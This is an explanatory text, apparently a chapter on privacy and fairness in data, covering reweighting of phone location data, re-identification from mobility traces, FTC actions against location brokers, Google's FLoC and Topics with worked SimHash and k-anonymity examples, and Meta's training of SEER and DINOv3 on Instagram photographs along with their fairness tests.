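Reweighting means counting some records more than others so that the groups in the data match their shares of the population. Suppose a town has 8,000 residents under 65 and 2,000 who are older. A company has phone location data from 800 of the younger residents and 50 of the older ones. In one week, 40 of those younger residents and 10 of those older ones visit a clinic.

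| Group | Residents | Phones | Weight (residents ÷ phones) | Phones at the clinic | Estimated visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 8,000 | 800 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 65 and over | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Of 850 phones, 50 were recorded at the clinic, which gives an unweighted estimate of about 590 residents. Weighting raises the estimate to 800, a clear improvement if the 50 older phone owners behave like all older residents.

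Now suppose that half of the older residents have no smartphone, and that 40% of this group visit the clinic because their health is worse. Older residents with phones visit at the 20% rate found in the data. The true number of visitors is then 1,000, made up of 400 younger people, 200 older people with phones and 400 without. The weighted estimate is still 800, because the weight of 40 makes each older person's phone represent 20 people with phones and 20 without, all assumed to visit at the same rate. The phone data can't be used to correct the weight, because they contain no information about how often people without phones visit the clinic. If the data included no older residents' phones, the company couldn't calculate a weight for this age group at all, because it would have to divide 2,000 by zero.

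Li and colleagues weighted each device in the Utah data by county, using its user's inferred age and income group, then adjusted the trips by mode of transport to match national statistics. They warn that weighting cannot fully compensate for people who generate no records, such as those without smartphones.

Weighting also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. If 13 older residents' phones had been recorded at the clinic instead of 10, the estimate would have risen by 120 people, while three more phones from younger residents would have added 30. The town could solve both problems by counting patients at the clinic door or asking older residents without phones how often they go.

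### Four points in time and space

Removing names does little to make a movement trace anonymous. A 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues used phone records that located 1.5 million people to the nearest mast and hour. For 95% of people, four random points from their trace were enough to distinguish it from every other trace in the data.

A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. If one person in 100 shares any given point, 15,000 of the 1.5 million share the first, 150 also share the second, one or two also share the third, and almost certainly nobody shares all four. Couples and colleagues share many points, so in reality the numbers fall more slowly, but the principle holds.

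To name someone in the data, an attacker must learn some of that person's location points from another source, such as social media posts, receipts or watching their commute. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) tested this kind of attack on 100,000 people in Japan. One point singled out about 13% of them, two about 97%, and three nearly everyone.

Making location data coarser protects people less than one might expect. In a test with 1.2 million users, *There goes Wally* (2018) found that complete traces stayed largely distinct even when locations were precise only to 25 kilometres. People who travelled far or covered a wide area were 100 times more likely to be identified than others.

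Other work qualifies the result. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) found slightly lower uniqueness in denser data, where more people were in the same place at the same time. It also points out that a test of uniqueness assumes the person is in the dataset and that the attacker's points match the records. Both assumptions may be false when someone compares two real datasets. Naming people from their traces alone can be harder still. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes an early experiment in which Krumm tried to infer the home addresses of 172 drivers from two months of data and correctly identified nine.

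Nine in 172 is a poor result for an attacker who wants to name everyone, but it is little reassurance to someone whose former partner or employer wants to find them, because that attacker already knows where they live and work.

### The FTC and the location brokers

The FTC has used its power over unfair business practices to restrict several location brokers. Some sold lists of people grouped by inferred traits, as well as raw location data. Mobilewalla sorted phones into "audience segments" according to the places they visited. Besides standard segments such as music lovers, it offered custom ones for pregnant women and young mothers, according to the FTC's complaint. Khan and colleagues also mention a segment for Hispanic churchgoers.

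Anyone can sort phones by the places they have been with a list of addresses and a simple rule, without clustering. The broker picks the churches and clinics and adds any phone that has been to one to the segment, so a plumber who repaired a clinic's sink might count as a patient. Even if nobody knows their names, people in the segment lose control over what others infer about them, which is the concern of group privacy.

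In June 2020 Mobilewalla used its segments to report on people protesting against the killing of George Floyd. The FTC said the report gave the protesters' racial backgrounds and whether they lived in the cities where they protested. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reported that the agency also alleged the company had tried to draw a virtual boundary around a workplace to track where union organisers went, and had once told a client which people were using gay dating apps.

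The FTC finalised its order against Mobilewalla on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued finalised order against Mobilewalla*. The order bans the company from selling sensitive location data and from collecting data in advertising auctions except to take part in them. The FTC had never before treated such collection as an unfair practice.

According to the National Law Review, a similar order covers Gravy Analytics, which the agency accused of sorting people by medical condition, sexual orientation, politics and religion. The company had 90 days to stop selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data.

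The longest case was against Kochava, a marketing analytics firm that the FTC sued in 2022. The agency alleged that Kochava linked precise locations to names, home addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). The firm also sold data on age, ethnicity, income and political affiliation, according to court documents cited in Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026).

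Kochava disputed the case for years. It refused to sign an earlier settlement in 2022 because, it said, the FTC had not clearly defined "sensitive location data". Its chief executive, Charles Manning, argued that the commissioners wanted to make an example of the company (AdExchanger, *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*). The objection about the definition has some force, since a church may also host a food bank or a polling station, and a firm needs to know which addresses to remove.

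On 4 May 2026 the parties filed a proposed order that forbids Kochava and its subsidiary from selling or sharing sensitive location data unless the person has expressly agreed and the data are used to provide something that person requested. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Willkie (2026). The order also requires the companies to assess their suppliers. PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* reported that it will last ten years from the day the court enters it. In June, Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still called the settlement proposed, while the Yale Journal on Regulation has described it as final.

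These FTC orders bind only the companies they name and mainly cover sensitive places. A location trace with no clinics or churches in it can still be unique, and its night-time pings still lead to a home. States also set limits, and according to Proskauer, their regulation had already changed the legal environment by the time Kochava settled.

Phone companies sold location data too. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to *location data*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Bode, Cushing and Masnick.

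### Better coverage and easier tracing

If the phones of older people, people in poorer neighbourhoods and others with few location pings reported more often, planners would serve them better, but they would also be easier to track. Suppose an attacker knows two moments when a woman was at a particular place, and the gaps in her trace fall at random. The chance that the data include both moments is 0.25% if they cover 5% of her hours and 25% if they cover half.

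Correcting the data creates a further risk, because an analyst must assign each phone to a group to weight the data by age or race. Li and colleagues inferred an age and income group for every device to make their Utah data fairer, while Mobilewalla inferred similar traits to sell them. A broker that holds such labels to correct its data can later use them for harmful purposes.

Privacy protections also create gaps in location data. The data supplier Cuebiq removed sensitive places from a dataset on New York, Seattle and Boston and blurred people's homes to the census block group, according to *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (2024). Removing sensitive places protects patients and worshippers, but a health department could not use the data to learn whether people from a poor district reach a clinic.

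The Utah team chose a different compromise, publishing the start and end of each trip only as a grid area and a half-hour interval, with the month and day of the week instead of the date. The records have no device identifier, so a reader can link the bus and train legs of one journey but not one person's journeys from day to day. This makes it much harder to match several known points to one person, but it also prevents researchers from studying individual routines. The records still list the junctions along each route, which may reveal more about where a trip began than the blurred starting area does.

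An auditor can sometimes find coverage gaps without labelling any phones. In the voter-roll audit, Coston and colleagues found the gaps for older and non-white voters by comparing totals at polling places, without assigning an age or race to any device. A health agency could use the same comparison to send extra masks to places with low coverage, but it would need to know who visits each place, and few places outside elections keep such a list.

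## Google's grouping of browser users by interest

Mobilewalla built its audience segments by choosing places and listing the phones that had been there. In 2021 Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which sorted web users into groups that nobody had chosen and did most of the sorting inside each person's own browser. Google dropped FLoC within a year. By late 2025 it had also dropped FLoC's successor, Topics, and most of the Privacy Sandbox, the programme that included both.

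### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. If an advertising company has code on both a newspaper's site and a shoe shop's, it can store an identifier in a cookie when someone reads the news and retrieve it when the same person looks at shoes. A cookie that belongs to such an outside company is called a third-party cookie. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) cites estimates from 2018 that many advertising and analytics companies could observe at least 91% of an average user's browsing history.

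In 2020 Google announced that its browser, Chrome, would stop supporting third-party cookies, as several other browsers already had. In Google's own 2019 experiment, disabling them cut the average revenue of the 500 largest publishers in the test by 52%. That probably overstates the loss from removing them for everyone, because advertisers in the experiment could shift their spending to users who still had cookies. Berke and Calacci cite other studies estimating that publishers gain only about 4% from targeted advertising.

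Google's compromise, FLoC, would show advertisers a cohort number shared by thousands of people with similar browsing habits, but no individual's history. The trial began on 30 March 2021 with 0.5% of Chrome users in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, according to EFF. Google chose the users at random without telling them, and they could opt out only by turning off all third-party cookies. Those cookies kept working during the trial, so trackers received the cohort number in addition to the data they already had.

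### From browsing history to bit string

The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* describes the algorithm. The browser listed the domains its user had visited in the previous seven days, counting only sites that loaded advertising or called FLoC themselves. It ignored the addresses and contents of individual pages. This list is equivalent to a very long vector with a 1 for each listed domain and a 0 for every other domain.

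SimHash, a method for shortening vectors while keeping similar ones similar, then turned the list into a string of bits. It uses random directions, each of which assigns a random number to every site. The browser adds up the numbers for the sites its user visited and records a 1 if the total is positive and a 0 if it is negative. Here are two invented directions for a web of four sites:

| Site | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
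|---|---|---|
| Recipes | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gardening | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Football | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Cars | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Four people then get these strings:

| Person | Sites visited | Total 1 | Total 2 | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Recipes, gardening | +1.3 | +0.3 | 11 |
| Ben | Recipes, gardening, football | +0.2 | +0.9 | 11 |
| Chloe | Recipes | +0.9 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Dan | Football, cars | −1.4 | −0.1 | 00 |

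Ana and Ben have similar browsing histories and get the same string. Every browser derives a site's random numbers from the site's name, so all browsers use the same numbers and can calculate their strings without sending their histories anywhere.

Google's server did have to count how many people had each string, and it used data from users who synchronised their browsing history with Google. It started with two cohorts, one for strings beginning with 0 and one for strings beginning with 1, and kept splitting each by the next bit as long as both halves had at least 2,000 of these users. Suppose that 5,000 people have the string 11, 1,200 have 10, 3,000 have 01 and 2,500 have 00. The server can split the people whose strings begin with 0, but not those whose strings begin with 1, because Chloe's half would have only 1,200 people. She therefore stays in a cohort of 6,200 with Ana and Ben.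 This has the same effect as merging small groups with their nearest neighbours.

The trial produced 33,872 cohorts, each defined by 13 to 20 bits. Browsers that visited fewer than seven eligible domains in a week were not assigned a cohort. In the browsing data that Berke and Calacci used, the median device visited fewer than seven domains a week, so a rule like this would leave out a large share of light users.

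The cohorts were also a rough guide to shared interests. The chance that two histories produce the same bit for a random direction is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their vectors. If two people each visit 20 sites and have 15 in common, the angle is about 41° and each bit matches 77% of the time, so the chance that all 15 bits match is about 2%. For two people with no sites in common, it is about 1 in 33,000. Members of a cohort therefore resembled each other far more than randomly chosen people do, but most pairs of similar people would have been in different cohorts.

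Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* notes Google's claim that FLoC achieved 95% as many conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) per dollar as cookie-based targeting. After the trial, though, Google published only the number of cohorts and how many it had blocked, not how useful the cohorts were to advertisers.

### What k-anonymity leaves exposed

A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Google set k at 2,000, so a website that saw only a cohort number could not tell which of thousands of people was visiting.

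Grouping users into cohorts hides a person's identity but not what the members have in common. If a cohort has 3,000 members and 2,700 of them read about diabetes last week, a site that sees a visitor's cohort number can be 90% sure that the visitor did too. Doubling the cohort's size would not help if the proportion stayed the same. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack, and it harms group privacy.

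The guarantee also depends on the members being real. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), a technical report reviewing independent work on FLoC, mentions attacks that create many fake users to isolate a real one. A cohort of one real user and 1,999 fake ones would still satisfy the rule.

### Blocking cohorts with t-closeness

To limit homogeneity attacks, Google added a test based on t-closeness. This standard requires the distribution of a sensitive trait in each group to stay within a distance t of its distribution in the whole population. Google applied it to visits to sensitive websites, and blocked a cohort if, for any sensitive category,

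share of the cohort's visits in that category − share in the whole population > t

Google set t at 0.1, or ten percentage points. If a category accounted for 5% of visits in the population, a cohort at 16% would fail and one at 14% would pass. A lower t would have protected people better but blocked more cohorts, making FLoC less useful to advertisers.

According to Digiday's *‘We can’t un-FLoC ourselves’*, the categories came from Google's advertising policies, which restrict targeting by race, religion, politics, sexual interest and personal hardship such as illness. The test blocked 792 cohorts, about 2.3% of the total.

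A fixed margin of ten points allows large relative differences for rare interests. If a category accounts for 1% of visits in the population, a cohort at 10% passes even though its rate is ten times as high. The test can also miss a concentration within part of a cohort. Mozilla gives the example of a cohort whose French speakers visit a sensitive type of site unusually often while its English speakers do not. If the normal rate is 5%, a cohort with 2,700 English speakers at that rate and 300 French speakers at 50% has an overall rate of 9.5%, assuming everyone browses the same amount, and passes. A site can usually see a visitor's language, so it could pick out the French speakers.

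The test's largest gap was that it looked at sites, not people. EFF pointed out that people with depression may browse in similar ways without ever opening a page about depression. A cohort could also consist mostly of people of one ethnicity who rarely visited any site that Google considered sensitive. In its *Early design review for the FLoC API*, the W3C TAG, a group that reviews proposed web standards, asked whether sensitive categories should differ between regions, and asked for an authoritative list of them that did not depend on a single company.

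A missing cohort number was only weak evidence that a browser belonged to a sensitive cohort. Chrome also withheld numbers from people who had visited too few sites, recently cleared their history or opened a private window, and it gave no reason when it did so. EFF was therefore only partly right to argue that blocking sensitive cohorts exposed their members because a browser without a number must have belonged to one.

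### Tracking people by their sequence of cohorts

Berke and Calacci tested FLoC on 2017 browsing records from 93,808 devices in about 50,000 US households. The market research company comScore had collected the records from households that agreed to install tracking software in return for cash prizes and free software. Berke and Calacci rebuilt the trial's algorithm and calculated each device's cohort for each week.

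A person's cohort number changes with their browsing. A website can use its own cookie, which Google did not plan to remove, to recognise a returning visitor and store that visitor's number each week. If two sites hold the same sequence of numbers and nobody else has that sequence, it identifies the same visitor on both.

The researchers split the records into 305,312 four-week sequences, using only those with at least seven domains in every week. A minimum cohort size of 2,000 produced between 97 and 100 cohorts a week. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks, and more than 95% after four.

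With 100 cohorts, the number of possible sequences grows a hundredfold each week, reaching a million after three weeks and 100 million after four. If people moved between cohorts at random, about 74% of the 305,312 sequences would be unique after three weeks and nearly all after four. The actual shares were lower, probably because people's habits make some sequences more common than others.

More users make the problem worse, because the minimum cohort size stays the same while the number of cohorts grows. Berke and Calacci estimated that the real trial's cohorts covered about 100 million devices. With 33,872 cohorts there are more than a billion possible two-week sequences, so two weeks could have been enough to single out many people. Adding other information, even just the user's US state, also raised the share of unique sequences.

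The finding is limited to people who browse regularly, because lighter users would have had gaps in their sequences. A tracker also needs to see the same person on both sites in the same weeks. Someone who reads a newspaper every day but visits a shoe shop once leaves only one number at the shop. Large advertising companies with code on many sites would have had this problem least.

Each of the obvious fixes has a drawback. Cohorts that never changed would stop reflecting people's interests, larger cohorts would give advertisers less information, and frequently clearing a site's cookies would log people out and empty their shopping carts.

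### Race and income

Households in the comScore panel had reported their race and income, so Berke and Calacci could check whether browsing differed between these groups, which Google's test had not done. They found statistically significant differences for every race and income group. One popular site, for example, accounted for 0.37% of the domains that Black households visited and 0.15% of those that white households visited.

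The cohorts did not reflect users' race or income. The researchers drew 520 samples that matched the US population by race and income, formed cohorts in each, and applied Google's threshold to each demographic group's share of a cohort. Cohorts exceeded the threshold no more often than they would have with random membership. The result held for several minimum cohort sizes.

Berke and Calacci offer three possible explanations. The differences in browsing may be too small to affect the cohorts, FLoC may group people by interests unrelated to race and income, or FLoC may not group people well. The SimHash calculation above gives some support to the third explanation. If it is right, the null result offers little reassurance, because a better algorithm could have made the cohorts more useful to advertisers and more revealing.

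The samples were also small, with about 22,000 devices each, so most tests used a minimum cohort size of 30 instead of 2,000. In a cohort of 45 people, the share of Black members can easily be five percentage points too high or too low by chance, which could hide a mild concentration of Black users. Volunteers who accept tracking software for prizes may browse more alike than the general public. Google did not publish a comparable check of the real trial.

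### Objections and Google's replies

EFF (2021) and Mozilla argued that FLoC would make fingerprinting easier. Fingerprinting identifies a browser by combining details such as its language, operating system and screen size. Mozilla described a fingerprinting technique that sorts people into about 8,000 groups. The technique cannot identify anyone by itself, but within a FLoC cohort of 10,000 people it leaves about one person per group on average. Google acknowledged the risk and said it would address it through its Privacy Budget, a separate plan to limit fingerprinting. EFF replied that no browser had implemented the plan yet and that Google should not add a new source of identifying information before implementing it.

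Another objection was that sites that already know who a visitor is, such as a shop where customers log in with an email address, could add the cohort number to that person's profile. Google conceded this in its description of FLoC, writing that information about a person's interests "may eventually become public". Mozilla added that because the number would be the same on every site, a company with plenty of data could sell answers to questions such as whether people in a given cohort like cars. A small site could then learn about its visitors without tracking anyone.

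EFF's broadest complaint was that cohorts could enable discrimination. An unsupervised algorithm forms them, so nobody decides who goes into each one, and an advertiser could exclude a cohort from job or loan adverts while claiming to target only behaviour. Basile Leparmentier, an engineer at the advertising company Criteo, described a more direct attack in which someone who wanted to harm LGBTQ teenagers could imitate their browsing, see which cohort that produced and then target it. Digiday cautioned that advertising companies stood to gain commercially if Google's plan failed, but this does not make the attack less plausible.

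Google told Digiday that it had spent months testing the algorithms and reconfiguring them to remove correlations with sensitive topics. When Congresswoman Yvette Clarke asked about bias at a hearing in March 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would apply its AI principles, which ruled out sensitive categories. EFF called the plan to keep checking and regrouping "both orwellian and sisyphean". To check cohorts for race, religion or health, Google would need to collect those details about its users, and every new grouping would need another check. The Dutch auditors of the student-finance system avoided part of this problem by using totals from the statistics office, but no such totals exist for browsing histories.

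Much of the dispute over FLoC was about what to compare it with. Google compared it with third-party cookies, which reveal much more about any one person than a cohort number does. Its critics compared it with a browser that blocks those cookies without replacing them. FLoC reveals more than such a browser, because any site can request the cohort number. The trial matched neither comparison, because it added cohort numbers while third-party cookies still worked.

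### Topics and the end of the Privacy Sandbox

Gizmodo reported that Firefox and Brave refused to support FLoC and that the search company DuckDuckGo released a tool to block it. On 25 January 2022 Google replaced the proposal with Topics, citing what it had learned from the trial and "widespread community feedback" (Goel, 2022, *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*).

With Topics, the browser still analysed its user's history, but it produced readable labels such as "Fitness" instead of a cohort number. According to Goel's *Topics*, the browser kept them for three weeks, and users could see them, remove them or turn the system off. The browser sometimes gave advertisers a random topic, which made people harder to trace. EFF considered Topics somewhat better than FLoC but objected that the browser was still tracking people for advertisers. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy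 Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that trackers could still re-identify users by combining their topics over time, much as Berke and Calacci had done with cohorts.

Google planned for Topics to replace third-party cookies, but it kept postponing their removal, partly because the UK's competition authority feared that the change would hurt Google's rivals. In July 2024 Google decided to keep the cookies (Fortune, 2024), and in April 2025 it dropped a planned prompt that would have asked users whether to allow them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On 17 October 2025 it announced that it was retiring Topics and most of the other Privacy Sandbox technologies because few companies used them (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

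Grib and colleagues had been visiting the 10,000 most popular websites every week since June 2025, and found that the decline began before the announcement. Google had approved 265 organisations to use the restricted parts of the Sandbox, but only 50 used any of those parts in the first week, and 41 did in January 2026. By then, about 17% of the sites where the researchers had accepted cookies still called Topics, and third parties set ordinary, trackable cookies on around 70% of them.

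Chrome's own figures show a steeper fall in the use of Topics, from about 13% of page loads in November 2025 (Xiao, 2025, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*) to 4.9% in June 2026 (a later message in the same thread). The engineers planned to disable it in stages and remove its code in Chrome 152. Google's *Chrome 153* (2026), published for the September release, lists several of the remaining advertising technologies for removal.

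Grib and colleagues suspect that only regulation could move the industry to more private advertising, since companies had little reason to replace cookies that still worked. Berke and Calacci recommend contextual advertising, which matches adverts to the page someone is reading, such as an advert for saucepans beside a recipe. The New York Times stopped selling targeted advertising through automated exchanges in Europe after the GDPR took effect, and its advertising revenue held up. A well-known newspaper with its own sales staff can probably do this more easily than a small site.

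## Instagram photographs used to train Meta's vision models

Meta, which owns Instagram, has trained vision models on billions of photographs that people posted there. Many of the people pictured did not post the photographs themselves. The models turn a picture into an embedding, which developers can use to recognise objects, find similar pictures or estimate how far away things are.

Meta chose the training photographs for SEER at random in 2022, but for DINOv3 in 2025 it used clustering to even out how often each kind of content appeared.

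### SEER's billion random photographs

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) describes SEER (short for "self-supervised"), a model trained on one billion public Instagram photographs. The team, from Meta and the French research institute Inria, left out pictures from the EU to comply with the GDPR but did not otherwise filter or balance them. SEER learned from the pictures alone, whereas an earlier Meta model had learned to predict the hashtags attached to 3.6 billion Instagram photographs.

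The training method, SwAV, makes two crops of one photograph predict each other's cluster. It works in five steps:

1. The computer cuts six crops from a photograph, two large and four small, and alters them, for example by changing the colours.
2. The network turns each crop into an embedding.
3. The computer compares the embedding with 16,000 prototypes. These are reference points that play the part of cluster centres, and the network learns them during training.
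4. For each large crop, a matching procedure produces a code, which divides the crop among the prototypes in shares that add up to 1. This is a soft cluster assignment, because a crop can belong partly to several prototypes.
5. The network predicts the code of one crop from the embedding of another.

For two crops, s and t, the penalty that training reduces is

loss = ℓ(zₜ, qₛ) + ℓ(zₛ, qₜ)

where

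ℓ(z, q) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ and pₖ = exp(z·cₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·cⱼ / τ)

- zₛ and zₜ are the embeddings of the two crops, and qₛ and qₜ are their codes.
- cₖ is prototype k, and z·cₖ measures how similar a crop is to it.
- τ, the temperature, was 0.1 for SEER. Dividing by such a small number magnifies differences in similarity.
- pₖ is the share that the network predicts for prototype k, and qₖ is the share in the other crop's code.

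The loss has two terms because each crop has to predict the other's code.

In an example with only two prototypes, the code of crop s gives 90% to the first and 10% to the second. If crop t has a similarity of 0.5 to the first and 0.4 to the second, the predicted shares are 73% and 27%, and the penalty is 0.41. Swapping the similarities would raise the penalty to 1.21. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty, so a crop of a cyclist's helmet and a crop of the front wheel from the same photograph end up with similar embeddings. Over a billion photographs, the network learns which things tend to appear together.

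The network could also lower the penalty by giving every picture the same embedding. To prevent this, the matching procedure spreads each batch of pictures roughly evenly over the prototypes, so common content takes up most of them. Content that appears in 5% of photographs fills about 800 prototypes, while content that appears in one photograph in 100,000 fills less than a sixth of one and shares it with other content. The transport planner's minority shared a cluster centre for much the same reason.

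Goyal and colleagues recognised that a network that is too small may learn only the most common content. An earlier model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had stopped improving after 32 million pictures, so they gave SEER ten billion parameters.

SEER still needs labels to learn the names of objects. Its developers trained it further on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before testing whether it could recognise objects.

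### From 17 billion pictures to 1.7 billion

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts by people aged 18 or over. The posts had passed the platform's content moderation. The team then kept about one picture in ten.

To choose the training photographs, Meta computed an embedding of every picture with its previous model, DINOv2, and ran k-means at five levels. The lowest level had 200 million clusters, with 85 pictures each on average. K-means then grouped those into 8 million larger clusters, then 800,000, 100,000 and finally 25,000. Meta drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion pictures from this hierarchy.

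A random sample would have copied the proportions of the pool. Balanced sampling instead sets the same limit for every cluster. *MarineSet* (2026), which applies the method to underwater sound recordings, gives the rule. If cluster j contains sⱼ records and the target is N records, the developer chooses the limit n that brings

Σⱼ min(n, sⱼ)

as close as possible to N. A cluster with fewer than n records contributes all of them.

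Take an invented pool of 1,000 photographs from which a developer wants 200. The limit that fits is 60.

| Cluster | In the pool | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant meals | 700 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) |
| Dogs | 200 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Bicycles | 80 (8%) | 16 (8%) | 60 (30%) |
| Hand-woven baskets | 20 (2%) | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) |

Baskets go from 2% to 10% of the training pictures, without the developer having to specify that baskets are rare or define what a basket is.

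Clustering at several levels matters because k-means splits common content into many clusters. If it put dogs into nine clusters by breed and baskets into one, an equal draw from the ten clusters would contain nine dog photographs for every basket photograph. Developers therefore divide the sample among the broadest clusters first, then divide each cluster's share among the smaller clusters inside it. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) does this with microscope images.

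To test the selection, Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on random pictures from the pool and another on cluster-balanced ones, each for a fifth of the full training time. Balancing raised accuracy at telling plant and animal species apart from 70.1% to 81.3%, and the score for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.2. On ImageNet's everyday categories, scores changed by less than one point, rising on one measure and falling on another. Balancing therefore helped most with fine distinctions, for which a random sample contains few examples.

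The final training set also included several public collections and pictures similar to those in selected research datasets. One of the public collections contains street scenes from Mapillary, so DINOv3 learned from the kind of pictures dashcams take.

DINOv3 trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network. The student receives ten crops of each photograph, of which the teacher receives only the two largest. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for parts of the picture that are hidden from it. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the model used 12 times as much training data as DINOv2.

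### Why a cluster is not a social group

Siméoni and colleagues overstate the effect of their sampling when they write that it "guarantees a balanced coverage of all visual concepts" on the web. The pool came only from Instagram, so balancing could not add anything that people do not post there. The clusters also depended on DINOv2's measure of similarity. Any two things that DINOv2 could not tell apart went into the same cluster, and balancing did not increase the rarer one's share of it.

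The smallest clusters can also run out of images, as Chen (2025) found with medical images in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*. A balanced sample of 10% of the data kept its diversity but remained uneven. Sampling evenly at one level of the hierarchy left the other level Chen examined almost as uneven as possible.

Perfectly balancing the clusters would not balance groups of people, because people appear in pictures of every kind. Suppose wheelchair users appear in 5% of the photographs in each of the four clusters above. They then appear in 5% of the pool and 5% of the balanced sample. Suppose also that members of an ethnic minority appear in 10% of the restaurant pictures, because many of them run restaurants, and in no others. They appear in 7% of the pool but only 3% of the balanced sample, because balancing discards most pictures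 of meals. A group often pictured with baskets would appear in a larger share of the balanced sample than of the pool.

Finding out which of these happened would require a coverage audit that labels the people in a sample of the photographs. For SEER, Meta estimated the countries and genders represented in 10 million of the billion photographs, and found 192 countries. This coverage is broad, but a country could be included with very few photographs, and the estimate did not cover ethnicity, age or disability.

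### How Meta tested for fairness

Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, designed three tests that work on any vision model:

- **Harmful labels.** The model labels pictures of people. The testers count how often its five best guesses include an animal, such as an ape or a pig, or the word "prison", with a confidence of at least 10% in the main results.
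- **Objects around the world.** The model names household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of about 16,000 photographs from 289 homes in 54 countries, sorted by income.
- **Similar faces.** The testers take a person's photograph, find the most similar faces in another collection by comparing embeddings, and check whether they have the same gender.

The face pictures come from Casual Conversations, a Meta dataset of paid participants in five US cities who stated their own age and gender. Annotators rated their skin tone.

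The SEER team used these tests to compare its model with one trained on ImageNet's labels. The table shows the results for faces. Higher scores are better in the first two rows, and lower scores are better in the rest.

| Test | Model | Women, darker skin | Women, lighter skin | Men, darker skin | Men, lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest face has the same gender | Labelled ImageNet | 58.2% | 75.1% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
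| | SEER | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Animal label | Labelled ImageNet | 2.3% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| | SEER | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| "Prison" label | Labelled ImageNet | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| | SEER | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

SEER did better than the ImageNet model for every group, and its largest gains were for women with darker skin. Some of the improvement came from size, since SEER has about 14 times as many parameters. A version of SEER the same size as the ImageNet model scored 78.2% for women with darker skin on the gender test, so about 20 points of the 32-point gain for this group did not depend on size.

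A third model learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels. It gave harmful labels almost as rarely as SEER, which suggests that using labels in the first stage of training caused most of the harmful results. But on the gender test it scored only 50.3% for women with darker skin, worse than the model trained with labels, so the Instagram pictures probably account for SEER's gain there. The indicators study supports this, since its models improved greatly on the gender test as the number of Instagram pictures grew from one million to 32 million, but barely improved between 32 million and one billion.

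Some percentages are based on very few pictures. Casual Conversations has only 62 faces of people over 70, so the 1.6% of them that SEER labelled "prison" was one person.

SEER also applied the labels "face" or "people" to 93% of women with darker skin but only 57% of men with darker skin. The SEER team suggests that the model learned more about women because Instagram shows more of them. The harm is mild, because SEER often described the men by a feature such as a beard, but it shows that over-representation in the training pictures can affect results even when the pictures are unlabelled.

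A model scores well on the gender test if its embeddings reliably separate men from women, which also makes it easier to sort strangers by gender. People who do not want cameras to do this have little reason to welcome a higher score. The test also has too few participants outside these two categories to measure how the model handles them.

### Objects in rich and poor homes

Meta has run the Dollar Street test on several generations of models. Each figure is the share of objects the model named correctly within five guesses.

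| Model | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled ImageNet | 48.3% | 77.9% | 54.2% | 76.2% |
| SEER | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

The accuracy gap between rich and poor homes narrowed from about 30 points to 21. The SEER team stressed that accuracy rose by 24% for low-income homes and 11% for high-income ones, compared with the ImageNet model.

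Counting mistakes gives a different impression. SEER made 22% fewer mistakes than the ImageNet model in low-income homes and 39% fewer in high-income homes. The ImageNet model was wrong about 2.3 times as often in low-income homes as in high-income ones, and DINOv3 is wrong about 3.3 times as often. DINOv3 makes fewer mistakes in low-income homes than any of the older models, but a larger share of its mistakes are in those homes.

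The regional gap partly reflects differences in income. Of the 62 low-income homes in the collection, 37 are in Africa and none are in Europe. Only three of the African homes have a high income. With so few homes, the test can hardly separate the effect of living in Africa from that of being poor.

Siméoni and colleagues report fairness results for DINOv3 only by income and region. A developer who wanted to use the model on pictures of people would have to test for differences by gender, skin tone and age.

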